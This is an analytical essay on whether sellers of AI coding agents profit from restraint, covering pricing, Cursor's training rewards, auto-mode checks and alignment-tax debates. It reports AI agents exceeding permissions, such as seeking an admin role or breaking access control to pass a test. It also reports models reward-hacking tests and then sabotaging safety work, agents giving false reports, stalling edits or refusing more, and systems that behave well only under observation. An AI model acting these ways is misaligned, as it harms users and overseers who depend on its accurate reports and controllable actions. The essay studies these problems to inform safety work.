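Charging per finished task seems to encourage restraint more than other pricing does, but it is rare. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public pricing pages of AI companies and cloud platforms in September 2026 and found no product outside customer service that charged for outcomes. In customer service, a company can count the conversations its software resolves, and Intercom charges $0.99 for each. Gupta works at Stripe, a payments company that the study leaves out.

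It is harder to define when a coding task is finished. If the contract pays when the tests pass, the seller spends less on computing by avoiding extra edits, but it is still paid in full if a small edit breaks something the tests don't cover. Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token use varies so much between attempts that it remains difficult to fix prices in advance, and predicts that usage-based pricing will continue.

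Researchers have proposed ways around the measurement problem. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment with a contract that used the length of an answer, which is easy to measure, to decide which answers deserved an expensive inspection. The buyer did 14% better than with the best simpler contract. A buyer of coding agents could similarly inspect only unusually large diffs. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes paying for verified work and making the supplier liable for defects, which resembles the guarantee that Akerlof discussed for used cars. In its simulations, agents told to get correct results at minimum cost used far fewer tokens than agents told to maximise token use, and did slightly better on the tasks. Because the second group was told to be wasteful, the result is weak evidence of how much ordinary agents could save.

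Some buyers have encouraged wasteful token use. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* cites press reports of workplace leaderboards that rank staff by how many tokens they use. An agent that doubles its token use would help an employee climb such a ranking.

### What the main products charge for

GitHub began charging for Copilot by usage on June 1, 2026. Customers had received a monthly number of premium requests, and GitHub (2026) explained that a quick question and a coding session lasting hours could cost them the same. GitHub had absorbed much of the rising cost and called the old system "no longer sustainable". Plans now include a dollar amount of credits, which the agent uses up at each model's price per token.

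Cursor had made a similar change earlier, arguing that a fixed price per request overcharged for simple requests and undercharged for difficult ones (Cursor, 2025). In August 2026, Cursor extended token prices to its automatic modes, which choose a model for each request, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

The next table lists individual plans in late 2026. The details come from GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. The prices for Claude and ChatGPT come from a Japanese price tracker, oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026).

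| Product | Monthly price | What the plan includes |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | $10, $39 or $100 | $15, $70 or $200 of usage at token prices (June terms) |
| Claude Code | $100 (Max) or $200 (Ultra) | A weekly limit, twice as high on Ultra, with credits for further use |
| Codex | $100, $200 or $500 (ChatGPT Pro) | Usage limits that vary by plan |
| Cursor | Part of a joint subscription with X and Grok | A weekly pool for Cursor's own models, with other companies' models at list price on higher plans |

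Large customers are more likely to pay by the token. Under some enterprise agreements, OpenAI charges for usage, including Codex, in dollars per million tokens. In April 2026 it also began selling Codex seats with no fixed fee (OpenAI, *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams*, 2026). In June it stopped offering those seats to new customers on its Business plan.

Individual plans mix two of the contracts in the worked example. Suppose a bug fix uses $0.50 of credits, so the $15 of credits in Copilot's $10 monthly plan covers 30 fixes. Suppose also that overreach doubles the usage. A developer who needs ten fixes a month still has credits left, and GitHub bears the extra computing cost. A developer who needs 30 runs out halfway through the month and has to buy another $15 of usage. Overreach therefore loses the seller money on light users but can earn it money from heavy ones.

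Higher token use can also lead subscribers to upgrade. Ultra has twice the weekly limit of Max at twice the price, so if the agent doubled its token use, a Max customer already at the limit would have to pay another $100 a month for the same work. But the heaviest subscribers can be expensive to serve. Quesma, a software company, cites an estimate that OpenAI's $200 plan delivered up to $14,000 of tokens a month at per-token prices, although temporary extra allowances may have inflated the figure. OpenAI would save money if those customers' agents did less unrequested work.

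None of these terms includes a fee for staying within the task or a refund for unrequested work. The companies cite computing costs and predictable bills as reasons for their price changes. The move towards usage charges weakens the companies' financial reason to prevent over-editing, but it gives customers a reason to care, because unrequested edits now use up credits they can see.

### How Cursor trains its own model

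Training targets are better evidence than prices of what sellers want an agent to do. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes them in unusual detail. Like Zhu and colleagues, the Cursor team used reinforcement learning, scoring the model's attempts at coding problems in simulated Cursor sessions.

The score depends on correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. The team says that a strong agent should make "the minimal changes necessary to solve the task prompt". It added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for bad habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When the model began writing long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, the team used further rewards to correct it.

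A separate penalty discourages effort that a task doesn't need:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns the agent uses, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 104 adds only about 0.5. In this example, an unnecessary step adds about four times as much to the penalty on a short task as on a long one.

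The penalty should reduce over-editing on small requests, since writing 60 extra lines takes tokens. It should do less to prevent dangerous actions, because a command that deletes a folder can be very short. The team said it wanted to answer easy requests quickly while allowing more thought on hard ones, so any resulting restraint is partly a by-product of saving time and money.

Cursor also tests restraint directly, including how the model handles ambiguous requests, whether it follows users' rules, and whether it avoids editing code when the user only asks a question. Cursor probably would not have built these tests if it thought customers did not care. But the report's main results are accuracy, token use and cost, so Cursor apparently expected those to matter more to buyers.

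### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor also trains on the behaviour of real customers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how the company releases a version, records how users respond, turns the responses into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor can release an improved version every five hours. In tests comparing versions among live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

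Recording which edits developers keep captures the problems they fix silently as well as those they complain about, but training on this record can reward unwanted edits. Suppose the reward is 1 if the developer keeps an edit, −1 if they remove it, and 0 if the agent makes no edit. If developers leave an unneeded check in place 80% of the time because deleting it is a chore, adding the check gets an average reward of 0.6. The model would learn to make edits that developers tolerate but may not want.

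The same reward can make an agent too cautious. A risky but necessary edit that developers keep only 40% of the time earns −0.2 on average, so the model does better by asking a question and editing nothing. Jackson and colleagues report a similar problem at Cursor, where Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. The company wanted a model that avoids "over-eager editing" but still makes edits.

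GitHub had a similar problem with a smaller product that predicts a developer's next edit. GitHub first trained the model on its own pull requests. In practice, the model performed worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub counted this caution as a failure and collected different data.

Any seller that trains on user reactions will also miss some of the harm its agent does. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which is too soon to detect a bug that appears a month later. Novices may keep code they can't judge, and customers who leave stop providing feedback. Rare disasters also barely change the average reward. If one session in 1,870 causes damage that is hard to reverse, as in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, a penalty of 1 for each of those sessions lowers the average reward per session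 by about 0.0005. A seller that wants to prevent such damage has to penalize it much more heavily or block it in the harness.

### Published rules and prompting guides

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models, in published rules, to stay within a request. OpenAI's rules for model behavior are in its Model Spec. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI asks that autonomous work stay within a scope shared with the user, which covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when the agent should pause to check. OpenAI also asks its models, when they transform code, not to change what a program does without the user's knowledge.

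Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do among the standards of a good professional. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic also warns against reading requests too literally. On long tasks, it wants Claude to find ways to avoid the delay of waiting for a human, for instance by making its choices easy to reverse. Both companies present these rules partly as a matter of safety, so the rules aren't clear evidence of customer demand.

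The prompting guides are closer to the market, because companies write them for paying developers. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 includes a suggested instruction to build exactly what the user requests, with no extra features. Anthropic acknowledges in its guide that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to over-engineer by creating extra files and unneeded abstractions. Sellers have little reason to mention a fault that customers haven't noticed. But Anthropic still released the model and left customers to correct the fault with a prompt, which suggests that it didn't expect to lose many sales over it.

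OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-5 offers developers different instructions depending on how much they want the model to do on its own. One set makes the model less eager to explore, and another tells it to keep working until it has solved the problem, without asking the user to confirm its assumptions.

### Advertising precise edits

Sellers have advertised restraint since at least April 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and announced that unnecessary code edits had fallen from 9% with GPT-4o to 2% in its internal tests. Sellers rarely publish figures on over-editing. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test, and Zhu and colleagues still found substantial over-editing in later OpenAI models.

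Most other claims come from customers whom the seller chose to quote. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it quoted Augment Code's praise for "more surgical code edits". When it launched Opus 4.1 that August, it cited the Japanese company Rakuten as saying that the model could find exact corrections without making unnecessary changes. These quotations are marketing and leave out customers who disliked the edits, but they are evidence of what Anthropic thought would attract buyers.

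In the Claude 4 announcement, Anthropic also promoted a refactor at Rakuten that had run independently for seven hours. It evidently saw no conflict in advertising small edits and long unsupervised work to the same customers. The two are compatible if the agent does a lot of work but stays within the request.

### Selling agents that ask less

Sellers have put more visible effort into reducing interruptions. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026, opened it to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that with frequent approval requests "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The company had also found that people who face constant requests stop reading them. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

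Sellers make the same appeal in customer stories. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. Like the praise for precise edits, the story shows what Anthropic wants to sell but doesn't show what a typical customer gets.

Anthropic also advertises auto mode as safer. In the study with paid testers described earlier, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in users and tasks.

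Some of the blocked actions clearly went beyond the task. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it because the role far exceeded the request. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether. The check has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions.

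Anthropic commissioned a test comparing its controls with OpenAI's when hostile text tries to hijack the agent. It reported that none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. A company would publish such a comparison only if it expected some buyers to choose an agent on that basis, although those buyers may worry more about attackers than about an agent that exceeds its instructions.

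### Charging for autonomy and giving restraint away

Sellers of coding agents compete on restraint, but mostly on preventing damage rather than keeping diffs small. They advertise controls against damage because customers won't leave an agent running overnight if it might delete a database. Small diffs matter less for unattended work, and sellers address them in occasional launch claims, prompting guides and internal tests.

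Pricing follows the same pattern. Auto mode's check uses extra tokens. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for those tokens, and it plans to do the same for enterprise and API customers. Sellers do charge more for larger amounts of work. Cursor (2026) introduced a team seat with five times the usage at three times the price, and OpenAI added a $500 ChatGPT plan for heavy users and doubled its Codex allowance a month later.

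Customers may value the check even though Anthropic doesn't charge extra for it. If they buy larger plans because they trust the agent to work unsupervised, Anthropic recovers the cost of the check through those plans. Restraint would then be profitable, but only when it prevents the kinds of overreach that would otherwise stop customers from leaving the agent to work alone.

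## Whether restraint that sells makes AI safer

Sellers seem to profit from restraint mainly when it lets customers leave an agent to work unsupervised. Such restraint makes the product safer for its buyers, but it may do little about the harms that worry safety researchers most.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

LessWrong describes an alignment tax of zero as the best case, because a developer who loses nothing by aligning a system has no reason to release an unaligned one. When the tax is above zero, companies and governments can agree to accept it, or researchers can look for ways to reduce it.

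Some alignment researchers hope for a negative alignment tax, meaning safety methods that also improve the product. They argue that companies will keep racing to build more capable AI whatever anyone advises, so these methods are the most likely to spread. If one improved the product enough, even a company indifferent to safety would have to adopt it to keep up.

Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. This training made GPT-4 less likely to give dangerous answers and also much more useful. All the leading labs use some form of it, probably more because it makes models useful than because it makes them less dangerous.

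Critics reply that the people comparing answers in the example rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarding harmlessness may have made the model less useful, since users often complain about refusals, and the gains from rewarding helpfulness may have hidden that loss.

Researchers can separate the two more easily for restraint in coding. In the training experiment by Zhu and colleagues, adding a reward for small edits also raised the share of bugs fixed, at least among bugs that a tiny repair could fix.

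A negative tax also doesn't guarantee that a company will pay for the work. Suppose a seller can spend $1 million either on training its agent for restraint, which would bring in $1.5 million, or on making it faster, which would bring in $3 million. Restraint would be profitable, but the seller would choose speed. A company with enough staff and computing power could do both, but companies often lack them.

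Even if safety work improves today's products, a dangerous advanced AI could remain easier to build than a safe one. Advocates of negative alignment taxes accept this and want methods that improve safety and performance together, so that the easiest way to build a capable system is also a safer one.

### The 3-to-12-month test

A related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to improve its finances over the next 3 to 12 months. An investment that the company expects to help with alignment but lose money over that period is an alignment tax. One proposed windfall is a research assistant that breaks each question into steps that users can check. Its customers need accurate answers, so making the system more transparent also makes it a better product.

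Auto mode in Claude Code may pass the financial half of this test, because customers who trust the automatic check can give the agent more work within weeks. Smaller diffs might also pass if they keep experienced developers from leaving.

Sellers are less likely to build protection against rare accidents, because it can take years to pay for itself. Suppose a control costs $1 million to build, and each year it removes a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the seller $10 million. It saves $500,000 a year on average, so the seller is still $500,000 behind after one year and $500,000 ahead after three. A start-up that plans only a few months ahead may never build it.

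The other half of the test is harder to apply. A seller that trains an agent to leave neighbouring code alone may have no view on whether this helps with future AI. In that case, the work isn't a windfall under the definition, however much money it makes.

Companies can also act only on opportunities they know about. Supporters of windfalls therefore want researchers to look for profitable safety methods and publish them, and governments to make unsafe methods more expensive. They also hope public awareness will let AI companies advertise safety, as Volvo did with its cars.

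### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax makes the system worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money and effort spent aligning it. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release.

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much computing, a tax of 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, which leaves out the single answer those tasks would have needed anyway.)

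The same measure works when a second model checks a coding agent's actions. Suppose a task takes a million tokens, including 200,000 spent on unrequested work, and the check adds 50,000. If the check prevented all the unrequested work at the start, the total would fall to 850,000 tokens, a tax of −15%. If only 30,000 of the million tokens had gone to unrequested work, the total would rise to 1,020,000, a tax of 2%. Checking therefore reduces the total only if the agent would otherwise have wasted more tokens than the check uses.

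Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who reach a model through an API can switch easily. But customers also dislike models that are hard to direct. When people compared answers to real prompts, they preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those from an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Restraint could be valuable in the same way, since an agent that does what the developer asked takes less effort to direct.

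Leike roughly estimates that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as models get more expensive. Training for restraint probably follows the same pattern, because a seller can reuse the same tasks and scoring rules on the next model.

Delay is a bigger problem if the seller wants evidence that disasters are rare. If damage occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is

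(1 − p)^n

A seller that sees no hard-to-reverse damage in n sessions can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is below one in 1,870, roughly the rate in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the seller needs about 5,600 such sessions. For one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Simulated sessions are quick to run, but they may not include the forgotten backup or misplaced password that causes a real disaster. Sessions with customers do include such things, but they happen after the seller has released the product.

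### Why restraint might count as safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes a common argument that powerful systems could be dangerous even when they pursue the goal they were given. If the goal depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often set the others to extreme values. The agent in OverEager that let everyone log in achieved its stated goal, "Make this test pass," by sacrificing access control, which the user hadn't thought to mention.

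A more powerful system could do the same to things that matter more than a login page. Restraint reduces this risk because it requires the agent to preserve whatever the request doesn't mention.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts model risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. In its example of a misaligned goal, a user asks the model to "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes every file. To reduce execution errors, OpenAI wants its models to control side effects and stay within bounds. Restraint helps with the first two risks but not with harmful instructions, where the danger is that the model does exactly what someone asked.

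Restraint is also related to corrigibility, which means letting people correct, redirect or shut down a system. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* describes a hypothetical AI whose developers reward it for having little impact, keeping its mistakes fixable, and shutting down when told. A coding agent that makes small, reversible changes and stops on request shows a mild form of this behaviour.

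An agent that makes small edits may still be hard to correct. It could keep every diff to one line and ignore an order to stop, while another agent could write far too much code but readily delete it all when asked. The first agent would score better on a benchmark of edit sizes, although the second is easier to correct.

### Whether habits learned in coding spread

Market demand for coding agents that stay within the requested task would do more for safety if training that restraint also made agents more careful outside coding. Most evidence that habits spread in this way concerns bad ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheated on tests by changing them, skipping them or hard-coding the answers. They report that this caused some misaligned behaviour outside coding, in evaluations that covered deception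 about tools and sabotage of oversight.

In related work reported in November 2025, Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model began trying to sabotage safety work at about the same point in training as it learned to cheat. The Anthropic team reduced this spread of misbehaviour with a method based on telling a model during training that it should misbehave. This suggests that a model's wider conduct may depend more on whether an act breaks a rule than on the act itself. If so, it matters whether an agent learns that extra edits are unauthorised or merely long-winded.

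Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good habits also spread to other tasks. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

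A version trained on conversations from many fields also got better at programming. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. This is a much broader example of a negative performance tax than the bug fixes in the study by Zhu and colleagues. But the model also refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5% before.

One of their control experiments gives less reason to hope that commercial training will make models safer. They used the same conversations from many fields but rewarded only general helpfulness and instruction following. None of the ten alignment and health tests improved significantly, whereas rewarding good traits had improved seven. Sellers of coding agents mostly reward something close to helpfulness and instruction following. A seller that treats restraint as one more instruction may therefore get smaller diffs without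 improving the model's alignment more broadly.

How far behaviour learned in coding spreads to other activities also depends on how similar they are to coding. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and measured how far 822 other prompts lay from that material in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Reformatting the training data, such as by turning advice into code, reduced the spread of misbehaviour by 52.5% on average.

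If good habits spread in the same way, restraint learned in code may barely affect how a model gives medical advice. It might still carry over to other work that an agent does by running commands, such as managing a company's servers, and that work may matter more for safety. A comment on Paul Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* argues that an AI takeover is most plausible when people use a model as an agent whose output a computer runs as commands, which is how coding agents work.

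A model trained to show restraint could still lose it when the harness changes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that developers often assume, without testing, that good behaviour from training will persist when a model gets new tools and surrounding software. The large differences between harnesses in OverEager and SNARE are a reason to doubt that assumption.

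No known experiment trains a model only for restraint in coding and then measures its broader behavior. Researchers could run one cheaply by comparing the two versions that Zhu and colleagues trained, one with a reward for small edits and one without, on tests of deception and resistance to oversight.

### Problems that customers cannot see

Sellers who train agents on customers' reactions may produce agents that only appear restrained. Suppose an agent makes 100 unrequested changes and developers complain about 40 of them. One new version makes 50 unrequested changes that are just as easy to spot, and gets 20 complaints. Another still makes 100, but mixes them with the requested work so that developers notice and complain about only 20. Both versions halve the complaints, so a seller who counts only complaints would reward them equally.

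In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth illustrates this problem with the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors even though the product is no better. Wentworth expects training on human feedback to have the same effect on AI. In one real experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to position itself between the camera and a ball so that people thought it was holding the ball.

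Critics of Wentworth reply that feedback can still do more good than harm, because it fixes some problems even if it hides others. Coding agents also leave better evidence than a robot hand does. The version-control system produces the diff, so a committed change appears there even if the agent's summary omits it. In the discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a sceptical commenter accepts that market feedback can work when enough customers can recognise a problem. Experienced developers can recognise an unneeded rewrite, but they are less able to check what an agent did on a server overnight. False or inaccurate reports from agents already made up more than a fifth of the complaints in Tang and colleagues' logs.

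Rare disasters are hard to learn from even when nobody hides them. Wentworth compares them to the harm from leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's health over decades. No short laboratory test would have revealed that damage.

Sellers can learn from accidents that most of their customers never experience, because they can combine records from many customers. If a seller handled a million sessions a day and one in 1,870 caused lasting damage, it would have about 535 cases to study every day. But it would profit from preventing these accidents only if customers heard about them or someone made it pay for the damage. And nobody has records of a disaster that has never happened, which is a serious gap if the first one can't be undone.

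### Harmful requests and people outside the sale

A perfectly restrained agent would do exactly what a thief asks, just as it would for anyone else. If a user asked for a program that copies customers' card numbers to a private server, the agent would write it and change nothing else. The customers whose numbers the program steals have no say in the request or the choice of agent.

Sellers deal with this by putting some rules above the user's instructions. OpenAI has top-level rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, and most of them are prohibitions, such as the one against helping to cause catastrophes. An agent can follow those rules and still show restraint in every task it accepts.

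The rules have some commercial value, because a crime committed with a company's agent can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its reasons for guiding its models' behaviour. Corporate customers may also want an agent that won't help a dishonest employee.

But refusals can lose customers too. Leike points out that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses, and that rivals with fewer safeguards became more popular. The products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason. The developer of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed sexual images from its training data. According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the backlash led people to train their own models, and at least one bought an expensive machine to do it. A seller whose product refuses too much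 may send some users to systems with no safeguards.

### More autonomy and more accidents

Even if agents become more restrained, customers may give them so much more to do that incidents increase. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and oversteps in 1% of them, which is one incident a day. A later version oversteps in 0.2%, but the customer trusts it with 1,000 actions a day, so there are two incidents a day. The customer is probably satisfied, because the agent does ten times the work with only twice as many incidents, but people outside the company who are affected by those incidents are worse off.

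Each incident may also do more damage, because people who trust an agent give it access to live systems as well as test ones and are less likely to be watching when something goes wrong.

However, customers who leave an agent unsupervised have a stronger reason to pay for restraint. In the example, incidents would stop increasing if the overreach rate fell to 0.1%, and a seller might well achieve that rate if customers demanded it before giving the agent more work. But customers would demand restraint with their own data, and would have less reason to demand it with other people's.

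### Systems more capable than today's

Christiano argues that people should judge alignment, the technical problem of building AI that tries to do what its designer wants, separately from how companies use it in current products. Companies can use alignment to make a model avoid politics, refuse sexual content or leave code alone, and customers can disagree about these choices. Christiano puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%, and worries that frustration with overcautious products could turn people against work on preventing it. A coding agent that keeps interrupting its users in the name of safety could add to that frustration.

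Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, accepts the point about backlash but thinks near-term work still helps with larger risks. Making self-driving cars reliable, for example, would require ways to detect unusual situations, which could be useful for other systems. Laws written for today's harms could also set precedents and create institutions for dealing with greater ones. Work on coding agents may similarly produce permission systems, action logs and automatic checks that a company could also apply to a more capable model.

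Those controls might fail if a model understood them well enough to get around them. Both the market and ordinary engineering rely on trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A system that behaved well only while people were watching would hide the faults that need fixing. In the discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, one side compares testing such a system to testing a student in algebra, where enough correct answers to varied questions eventually show understanding. The other side replies that correct answers show a student's ability but not their motives, and that training rewards a convincing appearance of obedience as much as actual obedience. Varied tests and unannounced observation still provide evidence, but that evidence is weaker the better the system is at recognising a test.

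Wentworth also argues that customers notice faults and companies fix them without any help from safety researchers. If that process is enough to make advanced AI safe, it will happen anyway, and if it isn't, a little more of it probably won't help. Critics answer that the problem could be anywhere from easy to very hard, and that if it is somewhere in the middle, finding failures early gives researchers time to develop better methods. On that view, restraint that sells is useful partly because millions of ordinary coding sessions reveal failures while most of them still do little harm.

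Customers can't provide this feedback on agents that a lab uses only for its own research. Leike notes that such systems don't compete in a market, so the lab can accept slower or more expensive agents for the sake of safety. But it also won't lose customers if it doesn't make them safer.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. To see how easily this could happen, they combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared it with their results on safety benchmarks. Two common tests of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the preference tests measured little that a capability test wouldn't.

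Ren and colleagues also describe an objection to "business alignment", in which aligning AI with human values is reduced to aligning it with what companies want from tasks such as code completion. Restraint could be an example of business alignment if it only meant pleasing developers.

By their test, though, restraint is distinct from capability, since the more capable models that Goel and colleagues compared didn't tend to leave less unneeded code. A company therefore can't expect restraint to improve just because its models become more capable, and a measured gain in restraint probably reflects deliberate work. But a low correlation with capability doesn't show that the work matters for safety, as Ren and colleagues point out about benchmarks in general.

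A separate worry is that customers buy more of an agent they trust, and the seller can spend the money on building more powerful models. If those models arrive before anyone knows how to control them, restraint has made the problem more urgent. Supporters of negative taxes reply that the money and competition are already there, so giving up a safer method would mostly leave companies using less safe ones. This reply is more convincing for a small improvement that any rival could copy than for one that made it practical to leave whole teams of agents unsupervised. Sellers could help settle such cases by reporting how a new method affects both restraint and general ability, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did for good traits and programming.

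### What needs rules, liability or outside testing

Customers have good reasons to pay for some kinds of safety but almost none to pay for others. The table roughly separates the two, based on who can see each problem and who suffers from it.

| Part of safety | Would customers pay for it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving unrelated code alone | Yes, if they read diffs | Public scores for over-editing |
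| Protecting the customer's own data and systems | Yes, especially companies | Shared reports of accidents |
| Reporting honestly what the agent did | Partly, since they miss some false reports | Outside tests with private scenarios |
| Protecting people outside the sale | Only if harming them also hurts the customer | Liability for the seller or the user |
| Refusing harmful requests | Some would, and others would leave | The same minimum rules for every seller |
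| Controlling systems that can evade ordinary tests | Hardly, before a disaster | Outside testing before release, and power to stop it |

Liability makes the seller or its customers pay for harm to others. Suppose a control costs $1 million and prevents an average of $3 million in damage, $500,000 of it to customers and $2.5 million to other people. Customers will pay at most $500,000 for the control, so the seller doesn't build it. If the law made the seller pay for even a fifth of the damage to other people, the control would also save the seller $500,000, which together with the customers' payments would just cover its cost. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe, because no company can pay for damage far larger than its own value, and a court can act only afterwards.

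Rules that bind every seller are better suited to safeguards that customers dislike. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain large alignment taxes unless someone enforces the same standards on all of them. Under shared standards, a seller that refuses dangerous requests loses fewer customers, because its law-abiding rivals have to refuse them too. Rules work less well against over-editing, because developers disagree about which extra changes they want. A seller can offer a setting for those changes more easily than a regulator can define which ones count as over-editing.

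Outside testing can find problems that customers and courts would see too late. Testers can plant a forgotten backup or a password the agent shouldn't use in thousands of projects and record what the agent does, without waiting for a customer to lose anything. They can also keep their scenarios private and, if the lab or the law gives them access, test models that a lab uses only internally. Their results affect sales only if buyers consider them, so for the most dangerous systems someone would need the authority to delay a release when a model fails.
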